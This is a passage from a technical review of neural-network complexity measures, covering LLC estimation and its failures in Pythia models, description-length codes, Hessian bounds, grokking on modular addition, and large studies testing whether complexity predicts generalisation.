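There is no proof that the estimator converges to the LLC. The LLC is defined using a ball around w*, which has a sharp edge, while the estimator uses a smooth penalty on distance from w*. Lau and colleagues show that the smooth version has its own learning coefficient and conjecture that it equals the LLC for suitable values of γ, but they neither prove this nor specify which values are suitable.

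A more common problem in practice is that the network is not at a minimum, although the theory requires it to be. Ji and colleagues work out the simplest case, a parabola ½(w − b)² measured from w = 0, where b is the distance to the true minimum. With nβ at 1,086, γ at 1 and b at 0.1, the estimate is −4.9, while the true λ is 0.5. The starting loss is only 0.005 above the minimum, but the samples gather around the minimum, so their average loss is lower than the starting loss, and the formula multiplies that difference by 1,086.

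A negative value is a sign of the fault, but slightly smaller offsets are harder to detect. With b at 0.02, the estimate is 0.28, which is plausible but barely half the true value.

### A test at a billion parameters

Ji and colleagues examined these problems in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model with 154 publicly released training checkpoints. They gave it strings of nested brackets and scored its predictions wherever a closing bracket came next. Because the task has a known algorithm, they could first identify which parts of the model performed the task and then check whether geometric measures picked out the same parts.

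They first checked how far ordinary SGLD moves the weights, running it on the whole model and on five of its components at four checkpoints, with two chains for each combination. They used settings from a widely used library for LLC estimation (γ = 100, nβ = 636 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, for 160 steps). Noise alone moves each weight by about 0.04 in that many steps, and the typical displacement was three times the usual size of a weight. None of the 48 chains ended in a region where the model's predictions were even roughly preserved.

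Meanwhile, the loss gradient fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings, so the average loss fell below its starting value. The estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, with a median of −172. A stronger pull did not help. Keeping the weights within 5% of their usual size would take a γ of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss has almost no influence on the samples.

With a much weaker loss term and pull, the estimates were positive but no more trustworthy. For the finished model, the samples had an average loss of 10.6 nats, compared with 1.4 for the model and 10.8 for uniform guessing, so the chains were sampling broken networks. These networks all had similar losses, so the estimate mostly reflected how far the model's loss was below theirs. Across the 154 checkpoints, the estimate's correlation with the model's loss was about −0.99, though much of this came from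 early training and the correlation was weaker after step 2,000. An LLC estimate of this kind could appear to track a model's development while adding little information beyond the loss.

These failures do not directly discredit the earlier Pythia estimates. Ji and colleagues ran short chains of plain SGLD on a narrow task, whereas Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned version, which adapts the step size to each weight. But anyone publishing an estimate should report how far sampling moved the weights and how it affected the model's predictions, as Ji and colleagues do.

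### Keeping the samples close

For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues abandoned the moving chain. They shifted the weights of one attention head or one MLP (a layer that processes each token separately) at a time, in random directions, by a set fraction r of the weights' usual size. They used only the shifted models that stayed close to the original by several criteria. For example, accuracy could change by at most two percentage points, and the KL divergence from the original predictions could be at most 0.02 nats. Every shifted model met the criteria in 99.96% of the combinations of component and checkpoint when r was 0.025, but in only 52% when r was 0.2.

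They also changed the loss to measure how far the shifted model's predictions diverge from the original model's, rather than from the correct answers. The original model then has a loss of exactly zero, so it is always at a minimum and the estimate can't be negative. The result describes how tightly the weights determine the model's current behaviour on the task, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

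With this loss, the Hessian is the same as the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sharply a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. The team calculated two estimates from the same shifted models, one using the real loss and one using the parabola given by the Fisher matrix. The difference between them is the part of the LLC estimate that curvature doesn't explain.

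At r = 0.025, the real loss was typically within 0.04% of the parabola. The part of the estimate not due to curvature reached 2.4% at r = 0.2 and 9.5% at r = 0.4, where many of the shifted models no longer met the criteria. Within the region where predictions were preserved, the LLC estimate was therefore almost exactly half the effective dimension. Toy loss B shows that the two can differ greatly in principle, but these measurements did not show that advantage of the LLC.

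The estimates also failed to level off as the temperature fell, which they should do because the true LLC is a limit. Ji and colleagues calculated the curvature part over a wide range of temperatures, and across much of it, each tenfold reduction multiplied the curvature part by about four. The eigenvalues had no clear gap between large and small, so lowering the temperature always added more directions to the count. A single value for one of these components therefore depends as much on the chosen temperature as on the model.

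Rankings made at one fixed setting were more informative. The team compared each component's LLC estimate with the effect of switching that component off. Across the finished model's 144 components, the rank correlation was 0.64 on synthetic brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ranking the components by the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues gave almost the same order as ranking them by LLC estimate (correlation of at least 0.997), so this curvature measure, which takes less compute, would have worked equally well.

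The rankings also depended on the choice of units, which would not change the true LLC. When the team gave every weight the same absolute amount of noise, rather than noise proportional to its usual size, the correlations with switching off rose to 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text. The new noise also differed in overall strength, so the units may not explain the whole change.

Estimates for separate components cannot be added to get the estimate for the whole model. The eight attention heads in the first layer had a combined estimate of 3.90, but their separate estimates summed to 4.14 because some of their weights constrain the same predictions. Switching off all eight heads together did far more damage than the total from switching off each one alone, because the heads can partly compensate for one another. A low combined estimate therefore does not mean that a group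 of components is unimportant.

During training, changes in a component's Fisher sum had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of switching that component off. Most of this correlation came from a trend that all the components shared. Pairing each component's Fisher sum with the median effect across the whole model instead gave 0.50.

The study covers one model and one synthetic task, and its careful measurements are limited to single components or small groups of them. The LLC of a whole language model could therefore still reflect something that curvature misses. Researchers who claim that it does should now calculate the curvature contribution on the same samples and report what remains.

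### Access and cost

The LLC estimator doesn't need the training history, and it takes much less memory than the Lanczos method, because the sampler keeps only the current weights, their gradient and a copy of the original weights.

Computing time depends on the length and number of chains. Lau and colleagues used a single A100 graphics processor. Each deep linear network took less than 15 minutes, including any training, and the small transformer took about half an hour to train and measure. Finding suitable settings requires trial runs, but these added little to the total time in these experiments.

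Estimating the LLC throughout training takes much more computation than estimating it once. In one set of ResNet-18 runs, the team trained for 30,000 steps and estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps, using a chain of 3,000 steps each time. Sampling therefore took three times as many steps as training, and its batches were four times as large, so it processed 12 times as many images.

The curvature comparison that Ji and colleagues recommend by example also takes a lot of compute. They used 128 Hessian–vector products to estimate each component's eigenvalues, or 18,432 for all the components at one checkpoint. That is feasible for a model with a billion parameters and a small set of bracket strings, but the compute required grows with both model size and the amount of text.

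## Checking whether the measures agree

If two complexity measures give different results for the same network, an evaluator needs to know whether one is wrong or they measure different things. The toy losses A and B are small enough for us to work out all four measures by hand. The table uses a tolerance of 2⁻⁸ for description length and α = 1 for effective dimension.

| Measure | Loss A (bowl) | Loss B (cross) |
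|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 2 | 2 |
| Description length | 8 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective dimension | 1.33 | 0 |
| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | 1 | 0.25 |

The parameter count ties A and B because both models have two weights. The other three measures all rank A as more complex.

For A, the four values differ only in their units and settings, and each becomes 2 when converted into a number of fully determined parameters. The LLC is 1, so doubling it gives 2. The effective dimension rises from 1.33 to 2 as α falls towards zero. Dividing the 8 bits by log₂(1/tolerance), which is also 8, gives the LLC.

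For B, the same conversion gives 2 from the parameter count, 0.5 from the description length and the LLC, and 0 from the effective dimension. The parameter count is too high because it includes both weights in full, however slowly the loss rises. The effective dimension is too low because the loss has no curvature at the centre of the cross, although it rises away from the cross. The LLC and the description length fall in between because both depend on the volume of the good region.

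Description length and the LLC agree closely here partly because we calculated the bits from the LLC and ignored constants. The random search described under description length takes about 8.3 bits for A and 1.2 for B, a ratio of 7 instead of 4. The ratio gets close to 4 only at much stricter tolerances.

A tiny change to B can also make the LLC disagree with the other measures. If we add a millionth of loss A to loss B, the good region at a tolerance of 2⁻⁸ hardly changes, so the sender still needs only a bit or two, and the effective dimension rises only to 0.000004. But the loss now curves upwards slightly in both directions, so its exact LLC jumps from 0.25 to 1, the same as A's. The good region shrinks at the faster rate given by an LLC of 1 only when the tolerance is far below a millionth.

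Real networks may have many such near-flat directions. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay on singular learning theory (the mathematics behind the LLC), warns that the theory's exact results assume exact singularities. It adds that with finite data, the theory's errors could be very large in models with many parameters. An LLC estimate made at a realistic tolerance may therefore be more useful than the exact value.

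### How far the Hessian limits the LLC

The Hessian does restrict the LLC, even though it cannot determine it. If the Hessian has rank r (that is, r nonzero eigenvalues) and d is the parameter count, then

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

Each direction with curvature contributes 1/2 to λ. In the other d − r directions, the loss has no second-order term, and it can't begin with a third-order term because a cubic falls on one side and w* is a minimum. Close to w*, the loss in these directions therefore rises no faster than a fourth power, and each adds at most 1/4.

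The lower bound is an established result. The upper bound deserves less confidence because it comes from a proof posted on an internet forum by someone who asked readers to report errors. The upper bound does hold for both toy losses. For A, the rank is 2 and both bounds equal 1. For B, the rank at the centre is 0, the bounds are 0 and 0.5, and the true value is 0.25.

In a large network the bounds can be far apart, because the upper bound is (1 + d/r)/2 times the lower one. That factor is 5.5 if a tenth of the eigenvalues are nonzero, and about 500 if one in a thousand is. The researcher also has to decide which small eigenvalues count as zero, and Ji and colleagues found no clear gap between large and small ones in Pythia-1B. The Hessian's rank is therefore a poor substitute for an LLC estimate on a real model.

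### A code whose length follows the LLC

Description length has a closer connection to the LLC. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code exists whose excess length is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Excess length is the number of bits used beyond what would be needed if the sender and receiver both knew the true distribution of the data. Here n is the number of examples, λ is the learning coefficient of the whole model for that distribution, and m is the multiplicity.

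In a regular model λ is d/2, which gives the classical excess length of half of log n per parameter. With a million examples, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has an excess length of about 10,000 bits, while a singular model of the same size with a λ of 50 has an excess length of about 1,000 bits.

The proof constructs the code as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions. Every distribution that the model can represent lies within a small KL divergence ε of one on the list.
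2. They give short codes to the distributions that fill the most parameter space. If half of all settings come within ε of a listed distribution, its code takes 1 bit. If a thousandth do, it takes about 10.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, transmits the code for the nearest one on the list, and then transmits the data encoded with it.
4. They make ε proportional to 1/n. With a shorter list, the cost of encoding the data would grow. With a longer list, the model's code would grow without any saving on the data, because n examples can't distinguish such similar distributions.

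The share of settings within 1/n of the true distribution is roughly n^(−λ) by the volume law, so specifying a region of that size takes λ log n bits.

Curvature affects only the bounded term, so two regular models with the same number of parameters can have different effective dimensions but the same leading term in this formula.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent draws from it. The parameters must lie in a bounded range, and the loss must be analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. There must be finitely many possible outcomes, and the model must always give each one at least some fixed positive probability.

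Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to accept for language, because each word depends on the words before it. Urdshals and colleagues call this assumption a severe theoretical weakness for language and suggest treating each full context window of text as one example. They also say their framework doesn't yet explain abilities that a model gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers use both to turn a text predictor into an assistant, so the theorem doesn't cover the models that a safety team would most want to measure.

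### From the ideal code to a rounding grid

Nobody can calculate the volumes that this code requires for a real network, so Urdshals and colleagues offer a less formal argument about rounding. A grid with spacing h divides parameter space into small cubes of volume hᵈ. If a cube may be no larger than the good region, the number of bits needed per weight is about

b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

This compares the two volumes without checking that the cube fits inside the region, and sometimes it does not. For example, if a model has two weights and the loss is w1², then w2 has no effect and λ is 1/2. At a tolerance of 2⁻⁸, the formula gives 2 bits per weight and a spacing of 1/4. Rounding could then move w1 by as much as 1/8 and raise the loss to 1/64, which is four times the tolerance. This happens because an evenly spaced grid gives both weights the same precision, although only w1 affects the loss.

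Calculating from curvature gives a different prediction. On a fine grid with spacing h, rounding errors behave much like random noise with a variance of h²/12 per weight, so the loss rises on average by about h²/24 times the total curvature (the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues). By this calculation, the coarsest acceptable grid depends on the total curvature, which can change while the LLC stays the same.

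### The Pythia experiment

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At a series of checkpoints during each model's training, they estimated the LLC and found the coarsest rounding grid that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. One LLC estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor.

Models with higher LLC estimates needed finer grids. Over the checkpoints the team used for its fits, the relationship was close to linear, with an R² of at least 0.98 for every fit. The team takes this as support for its LLC estimates.

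The team fitted the lines to only some of the checkpoints. It used training steps 2,000 to 90,000 and excluded later ones because the original training runs looked unstable. It dropped step 90,000 for the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models because the rounding procedure failed there. It also left out some of the remaining points without giving a rule for which to exclude. The R² therefore applies to the stretches where the relation was linear, and overstates how well a line fits all of training.

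It is also unclear whether the fitted line relates the LLC to bits or to the number of grid levels. The formula predicts that bits per weight rise in proportion to the LLC, and the paper's introduction describes the results in bits, but its results section and captions refer to levels. Bits are the logarithm of the number of levels, so a straight line in levels would be a curve in bits. The quality of the fit may not show which relationship is linear. If the number of levels doubles over the fitted range, a relationship that is exactly linear in bits will still fit a line in levels with an R² of about 0.99.

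A more serious problem is that the formula predicts far too few bits per weight. The LLC estimates were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. For a λ of 300 and a billion parameters, the formula gives 0.0000003 bits per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, but even the coarsest grid the method allows takes 2 bits. The formula omits a constant from the volume law that could account for the missing bits, but then the LLC would account for almost none of the total. The formula therefore does not explain the correlation found in the experiment.

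Training time could explain the agreement, because both the LLC estimates and the number of levels rose as training continued. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the levels against training step gives similar curves. Two quantities that rise steadily will fit a line fairly well. For example, the logarithm and the fifth root of the step number have nothing to do with a network's complexity, but they fit a line with an R² of 0.99 at checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2,000 to 90,000 steps.

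A better test would compare models at the same training step, or check whether the two measures still correlate after removing the shared trend. Comparing Pythia models of different sizes would not help much, because the team used different sampler step sizes for different models and considers its estimates comparable only within one model.

One of the excluded checkpoints offers some evidence that the measures agree. At step 90,000 of the 14-million-parameter model, the LLC estimate was very large and the rounding procedure failed, so something other than training time affected both measures. But a few unusually large weights might have disrupted both methods without any change in complexity.

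Even a real relation between the LLC and compressibility might come from curvature. The team sampled with γ = 300 and nβ = 30. By Ji and colleagues' formula, if the loss is a parabola in every direction, these settings give an LLC estimate equal to half the effective dimension at α = 10. The team didn't compare its results with any Hessian-based measure, so we can't tell whether the LLC predicts compressibility better than effective dimension would.

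The relation was weaker or less clear for other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights:

| Method | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding, clipping extreme weights at the best point | Linear over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding without clipping | Rises, but lines fit less well |
| Low-rank factorisation | Mostly rises, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerable noise mostly falls, as expected |
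| The same amount of noise on every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads | Not compared |

Urdshals and colleagues did not factorise the vocabulary tables, which hold most of the smaller models' parameters, so factorisation reveals little about those models. They suspect that the growth of the weights during training complicates the equal-noise results. In the pruning test, they removed attention heads at random and retrained for 1,000 steps, but the loss curves were too irregular to give a meaningful threshold.

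These results suggest that a Pythia model's LLC estimate and the precision its weights need tend to rise together during training. They don't yet show that either measure could replace the other when a safety team compares two finished models.

### Modular addition

A small task with a known solution is a better test of whether the measures respond to what a network has learned. One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so modulo 53, 50 + 10 = 7. A network can memorise the sums it sees in training or learn a method that works for all of them. Neel Nanda and colleagues traced the general method in a small transformer to a circuit that represents numbers as waves of different frequencies.

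Networks trained on sums often memorise the training examples first and learn a general method later. They soon get every training example right while still failing on the sums held back for testing, and much later their test accuracy rises sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Training accuracy is already perfect before the improvement, so it cannot distinguish a network that has memorised the examples from one that has learned the general method.

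Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimated the LLC during grokking. They used two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that squared their inputs, set the modulus to 53, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved. Although the estimate used only the training data, its curve closely resembled the loss curve on the held-back sums. The paper cites a 2023 hackathon project by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob that found something similar.

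Within a single run, the estimate is higher for the memorising solution than for the general one, as it should be for a complexity measure. A steady upward trend during training might explain the Pythia result, but it can't explain this one, because here the estimate falls as training continues.

The study's exact formulas give the opposite ranking. For a network with K hidden neurons and a modulus of p, they are:

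| Solution | Formula for λ | Value at p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| General | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The two formulas are not directly comparable. The memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, so it counts only the degrees of freedom in the second layer. The general formula counts both layers and removes only one redundant direction per neuron. Its value is within 1% of 81,408, the λ of a regular model with the same 162,816 weights.

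Cullen and colleagues describe the general formula as a reference value and say that a trained network may function like a narrower one. If the network effectively used 343 neurons or fewer, its λ would fall below the top of the memorising range, and with 35 or fewer it would fall below the bottom. The theory is therefore consistent with the expected ranking but does not predict it.

The final LLC estimate also rose in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width learned to generalise. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network is more than a small solution with idle neurons added. An evaluator can therefore find very different LLCs in networks that solve the same task equally well, and the difference may mostly reflect their size.

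The same experiment shows that the LLC and curvature don't always change together. The team estimated curvature as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which peaked with the LLC before the network generalised and then fell. Once accuracy on both sets of sums had levelled off, the LLC estimate kept falling to a plateau while the curvature started to rise. Ji and colleagues found almost no difference between the LLC and curvature in small regions around Pythia-1B's weights, so how closely the measures agree depends on the kind of network.

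Cullen and colleagues did not compress their networks, but this late stage would be a good time to do it. As the LLC falls, the networks should tolerate coarser rounding grids if their compressibility by rounding depends on the LLC, but need finer ones if it depends on total curvature.

A prequential code should favour the general solution almost automatically. Addition modulo 53 has 2,809 possible input pairs, and a uniform code takes 5.7 bits for each answer, or about 16,100 bits in total. After seeing half the answers, a network that has only memorised them will predict the rest no better than chance, so encoding the rest will take at least about 8,000 more bits. A network that has found the general method can encode them in very few. The code length therefore depends on whether the sender trains long enough at each block to reach the general solution.

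*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* describes an experiment that could serve as a control. In modular addition, a + b and b + a have the same answer. When the team put both orders of each sum in the same half of the data, the network did not generalise in any of ten runs. The model, training settings and number of examples (about 4,700) were the same as in runs that did generalise. Generalisation gradually returned as the share of pairs kept together fell towards 70%. An ordinary random split keeps about 50% of pairs together.

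Comparing the two kinds of run at the same training step would remove the effects of size, training time and training accuracy. If the LLC measures what the network has learned, it should be higher in the runs that never generalise. Two other proposed signs of grokking did poorly in this comparison. Spikes in the training loss appeared in both kinds of run, and the wave pattern appeared weakly even in runs that didn't generalise.

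### A low LLC with a complicated function

The modular addition results leave open whether the LLC tracks the simplicity of the function or only how the network represents it. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that a low LLC need not mean a simple function. His example is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

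The training data consist of one point, (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it perfectly. Most people would call the constant function the simplest. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest LLC because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, so the theory's preference for low LLCs would favour the most complicated of the five.

This is not quite right as a claim about the LLC. With that single data point, changing θ₁ always changes the output, so the loss rises quadratically in one direction and λ is 1/2 for all five functions. If we measure each function on varied inputs, using its own outputs as the correct answers, each of the five terms contributes 1/2 and λ is always 5/2. The multiplicity does differ, and can reach 11 for x⁴ but only 7 for the constant. Skalse is right that more of the parameter space lies close to x⁴, but the LLC doesn't reflect this.

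A smaller model illustrates his point without this problem. Let f(x) = a³ + bx⁴, and again use each function's own outputs as the correct answers. For the function x⁴, a is 0, so the loss rises only as the sixth power of a, and λ is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. For the constant function 1, a is 1 and the loss rises as a parabola in both directions, so λ is 1. The constant function is simpler but has the higher LLC. Lau and colleagues' example of a lookup table with a λ of 1/16 supports the same conclusion.

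Daniel Murfet, who worked on both the LLC estimator and the description-length theorem, agreed in the comments on Skalse's post that such models exist. In his view, the LLC measures the complexity of representing a distribution with the parameters of a particular model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the model. He also accepted that the theory explains how models with excess parameters can generalise, but not yet why neural networks in particular do so on real data.

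This leaves less disagreement than the title of Skalse's post suggests. Skalse expects low LLCs to go with simple functions in neural networks, and calls his own polynomial pathological. But he argues that the mathematics doesn't establish this link without a further assumption about how a network's parameters map to functions, and he thinks researchers should study that map directly.

In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) explores another way to have a low LLC without a short description. He considers a computer program whose instructions the machine sometimes misreads, and treats the chance of misreading each symbol as a parameter. A bit can add as much as 1/2 to the LLC if a single misreading of it can change the output, but it adds at most 1/(s + 2) if the program still gives the right answer after s misreadings of that bit.

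| Misreadings the program can tolerate | Most that the bit can add to λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 |

Two programs of equal length can have different LLCs if one corrects its errors and the other does not. With error correction, several errors must happen together before the output changes. When errors are rare, this is so unlikely that the loss rises very slowly. A programmer can get this protection by having the machine run the program several times and take a majority vote.

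Nobody knows whether training favours error correction in neural networks. Murfet suggests that a possible case is "backup heads", which are transformer attention heads that take over when others fail. If he is right, a behaviour with several backups could have a low LLC and still be hard to remove.

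## Testing complexity against performance on fresh data

The simplest check on whether complexity predicts behaviour uses image classifiers. A researcher measures a network's complexity, then tests it on new images of the same kind as its training images. Researchers usually compare complexity with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on fresh data. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap was 14.25 percentage points for the network trained on true labels and 90.22 points for the one trained on random labels.

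If a measure reflects how much a network has memorised, it should be lower when the gap between the network's performance on training data and on fresh data is smaller. Distinguishing networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones is an easy version of this test, because their gaps are very different. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, warn that such sets of networks are artificial, and that conclusions from them may not hold for ordinary networks. A developer choosing between two networks trained on the same real data may face gaps that differ by only a percentage point or two.

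### A fair comparison with raw size

A fair test has to rule out the other things that could make complexity and the gap rise together. One procedure is as follows:

1. Train many networks, changing one training choice at a time, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) or the batch size (the number of examples per step).
2. Stop every network at the same training loss. Otherwise, a network that trained for longer may have both a higher complexity and a larger gap.
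3. Compare networks with the same number of parameters, and count how often the more complex one has the larger gap.
4. Check whether the measure adds anything to what the training choice already predicts.

The Pythia experiment shows why the second step matters, since training time alone could explain why its two measures rose together.

Researchers often have only a set of networks of mixed sizes. They can then calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly complexity and the outcome would correlate if size did not vary. Suppose complexity correlates 0.80 with the outcome, size correlates 0.85 with the outcome, and complexity and size correlate 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation between complexity and the outcome is

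(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15

If complexity were only a stand-in for size, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Subtracting this from the observed correlation leaves 0.035, which the denominator rescales to allow for the variation that size already explains.

Although complexity has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, its partial correlation is only 0.15 once size is held fixed, which means it accounts for about 2% of the variation that size leaves unexplained. Size has a partial correlation of 0.50 once complexity is held fixed, so it is clearly the better predictor. If complexity had correlated 0.76 with the outcome instead of 0.80, its partial correlation would have been slightly negative. With fewer than about 170 networks, a partial correlation of 0.15 is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual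 95% level.

Partial correlation assumes that size has a straight-line relation to both complexity and the outcome. If either relation is curved, some of the effect of size remains in the result. Comparing networks of equal size avoids this problem.

### Ten thousand image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first large-scale study of this kind. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They varied seven training choices:

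- batch size
- learning rate
- depth
- width
- the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights
- dropout, which switches off random units during training
- weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero

The team trained each network until its loss reached a fixed threshold, then calculated 40 complexity measures for it. None of the measures could use held-out data.

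The study scored each measure with Kendall's rank coefficient. For each pair of networks, the coefficient adds a point if the network with the higher complexity also has the larger generalization gap, and subtracts a point if it has the smaller one. The score is the average over all pairs and runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the measure ranks three pairs in four correctly, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing.

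A measure can get a respectable score across all the networks without capturing much. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that records a network's depth perfectly, but orders networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.362. They therefore also calculated the coefficient within small groups of networks that differed in only one of the seven choices, averaged it for each choice, then averaged the seven results. The depth measure scores only 0.11 by this stricter method, because it contains no information about the other six choices.

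Five of the seven choices leave the number of parameters unchanged. Within those groups, the networks have equal size and nearly equal training loss, so neither can explain a difference in the gap. This is close to the comparison a safety team would want.

Sharpness measures did best overall. A solution is sharper if less random noise in its weights is enough to raise the training error by a set amount. Measures based on the size of the weights did worse, and many correlated negatively with the gap when training involved more randomness. One well-known theoretical bound multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. It had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so networks that were more complex by this measure tended to have smaller gaps. Some measures of the training process, such as its speed and the noise in its gradients, also helped predict the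 gap.

Sharpness is related to effective dimension, which counts sharply curved directions, and to the LLC. Lau and colleagues note that their LLC estimator resembles the noise-based sharpness measures. The 2019 results were therefore encouraging for both effective dimension and the LLC, although the study predates the LLC estimator.

### Why averages hid failures

The stricter score still averages over thousands of small comparisons. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against judging a theory this way, because an average can look good even when the theory fails completely in some settings. A theory that explains why networks generalise should make reasonable predictions in every setting it claims to cover.

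Suppose a measure ranks 95% of pairs correctly in 19 settings and every pair wrongly in a twentieth. Its average accuracy would be about 90%, but it would be less accurate than random guessing on networks like those in the twentieth setting.

Dziugaite and colleagues trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying width, depth, learning rate and the number of training examples. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. They scored each measure by how often, in its worst setting, it wrongly predicted whether a change in training would raise or lower the generalization gap. Every measure, including those that did well on average, was wrong 100% of the time for at least one kind of change.

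The failures depended on what the team changed. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of adding training examples. The effects of changing width and depth were hard to predict with any measure, though some noise-based measures worked in a large share of the settings. Measures based on weight size predicted the effect of changing the learning rate better than the others did, despite performing poorly in 2019.

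Judging a measure by its worst setting is strict, since one unusual case can rule out a measure that is useful almost everywhere. Dziugaite and colleagues use the result as a starting point for finding out where each measure fails, and they don't require accuracy in every conceivable setting. A safety team has a further reason to care about the worst case, because it usually won't know which tested setting its model resembles. *Position* (2025) makes the related argument that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

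Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a measure can predict well without being a cause. A linear classifier labels each point by which side of a boundary it falls on, and multiplying all its weights by 10 doesn't move the boundary. But a standard bound on its error is proportional to the length of the weight vector, so the bound becomes ten times larger. The bound is informative for classifiers trained with a particular method, because that method gives short weight vectors when the data are easy to separate. It becomes useless if someone rescales the weights after training.

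### One study for each measure

More recent work has tested effective dimension, description length and the LLC on image classifiers.

| | Effective dimension | Description length | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Maddox and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Lau and colleagues |
| Networks | Number not given with the correlations | 540 on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 | 110 in the main runs |
| Was size fixed? | No, except along some curves in one experiment | Partly | Yes |
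| Was size scored as a rival predictor? | No | No | Not needed |
| Language models | Not tested | Left to future work | One small model, not tested on this question |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. The designs differ too much for the table to show which measure is best, and none of the teams tested its measure against the other two.

### Effective dimension and double descent

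As a network gets wider, its loss on fresh data can fall, rise, then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Maddox and colleagues reproduced it in a linear model with 200 data points, 20 useful features and a growing number of noise features. When the number of features is close to the number of data points, the model can fit every point only with finely tuned weights, which give poor predictions on new data. With many more features, a much larger region of weights fits the data, and training finds solutions that depend less on the weights' exact values.

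Adding parameters to a network first improves its performance on fresh data, then worsens it, then improves it again, so parameter count is not a reliable guide. Maddox and colleagues tested whether effective dimension was a better guide. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-100 and calculated effective dimension from the training data alone. Among networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly, effective dimension was high in those just wide enough to do so. It fell as width increased, and so did loss on fresh data.

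The team then compared effective dimension with several other measures. The table gives each measure's correlation with the generalisation gap among networks with low training loss.

| Measure | ResNet-18, varying width | Convolutional networks, varying width and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Path-norm | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Sharpness, equal noise on every weight | −0.86 | −0.89 |
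| Sharpness, noise scaled to each weight | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Path-norm is a simple summary of the weights that uses no data or curvature. It is calculated by squaring every weight, feeding an input of all ones through the network, adding up the outputs and taking the square root. Its logarithm predicted performance about as well as effective dimension did. Across the two experiments, each measure had the higher correlation in three of six comparisons, which covered test loss, test error and the generalisation gap. Maddox and colleagues still prefer effective dimension because it is more clearly connected to what the network computes, and they found log path-norm sensitive to details such as model size. These are reasonable grounds, but the correlations alone don't favour effective dimension.

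The sharpness results show a failure that an average could hide. The measure with equal noise on every weight comes from Jiang and colleagues' study, where sharpness did best overall, but here its correlation is strongly negative. The total length of a random noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so if a network has four times as many weights, the noise on each must be half as large to keep the same total length. The measure is one divided by the square of the tolerable noise per weight, so it becomes four times as large even if the wider network is no more sensitive to noise of the same total length. When width varies, the measure therefore partly reflects the number of parameters.

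The case for effective dimension is also weaker because parameter count should rank the networks with low training loss nearly as well, with the order reversed. Among those networks, the wider ones had lower effective dimension and performed better. The team doesn't report parameter count's correlation with performance, however. Effective dimension does have the advantage that a lower value has the same meaning when comparing any two networks in this group, whereas the effect of width on performance changes direction near the point where networks can only just fit the data.

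The experiment that varied both width and depth gives better evidence. Maddox and colleagues drew curves connecting networks with equal parameter counts (100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 1.6 million). Among the networks with low training loss, deep ones tended to have lower effective dimension and lower test loss than wide, shallow ones. Effective dimension could therefore distinguish between networks with the same parameter count. However, depth would have distinguished them too, and the team gives no correlation for networks matched on size.

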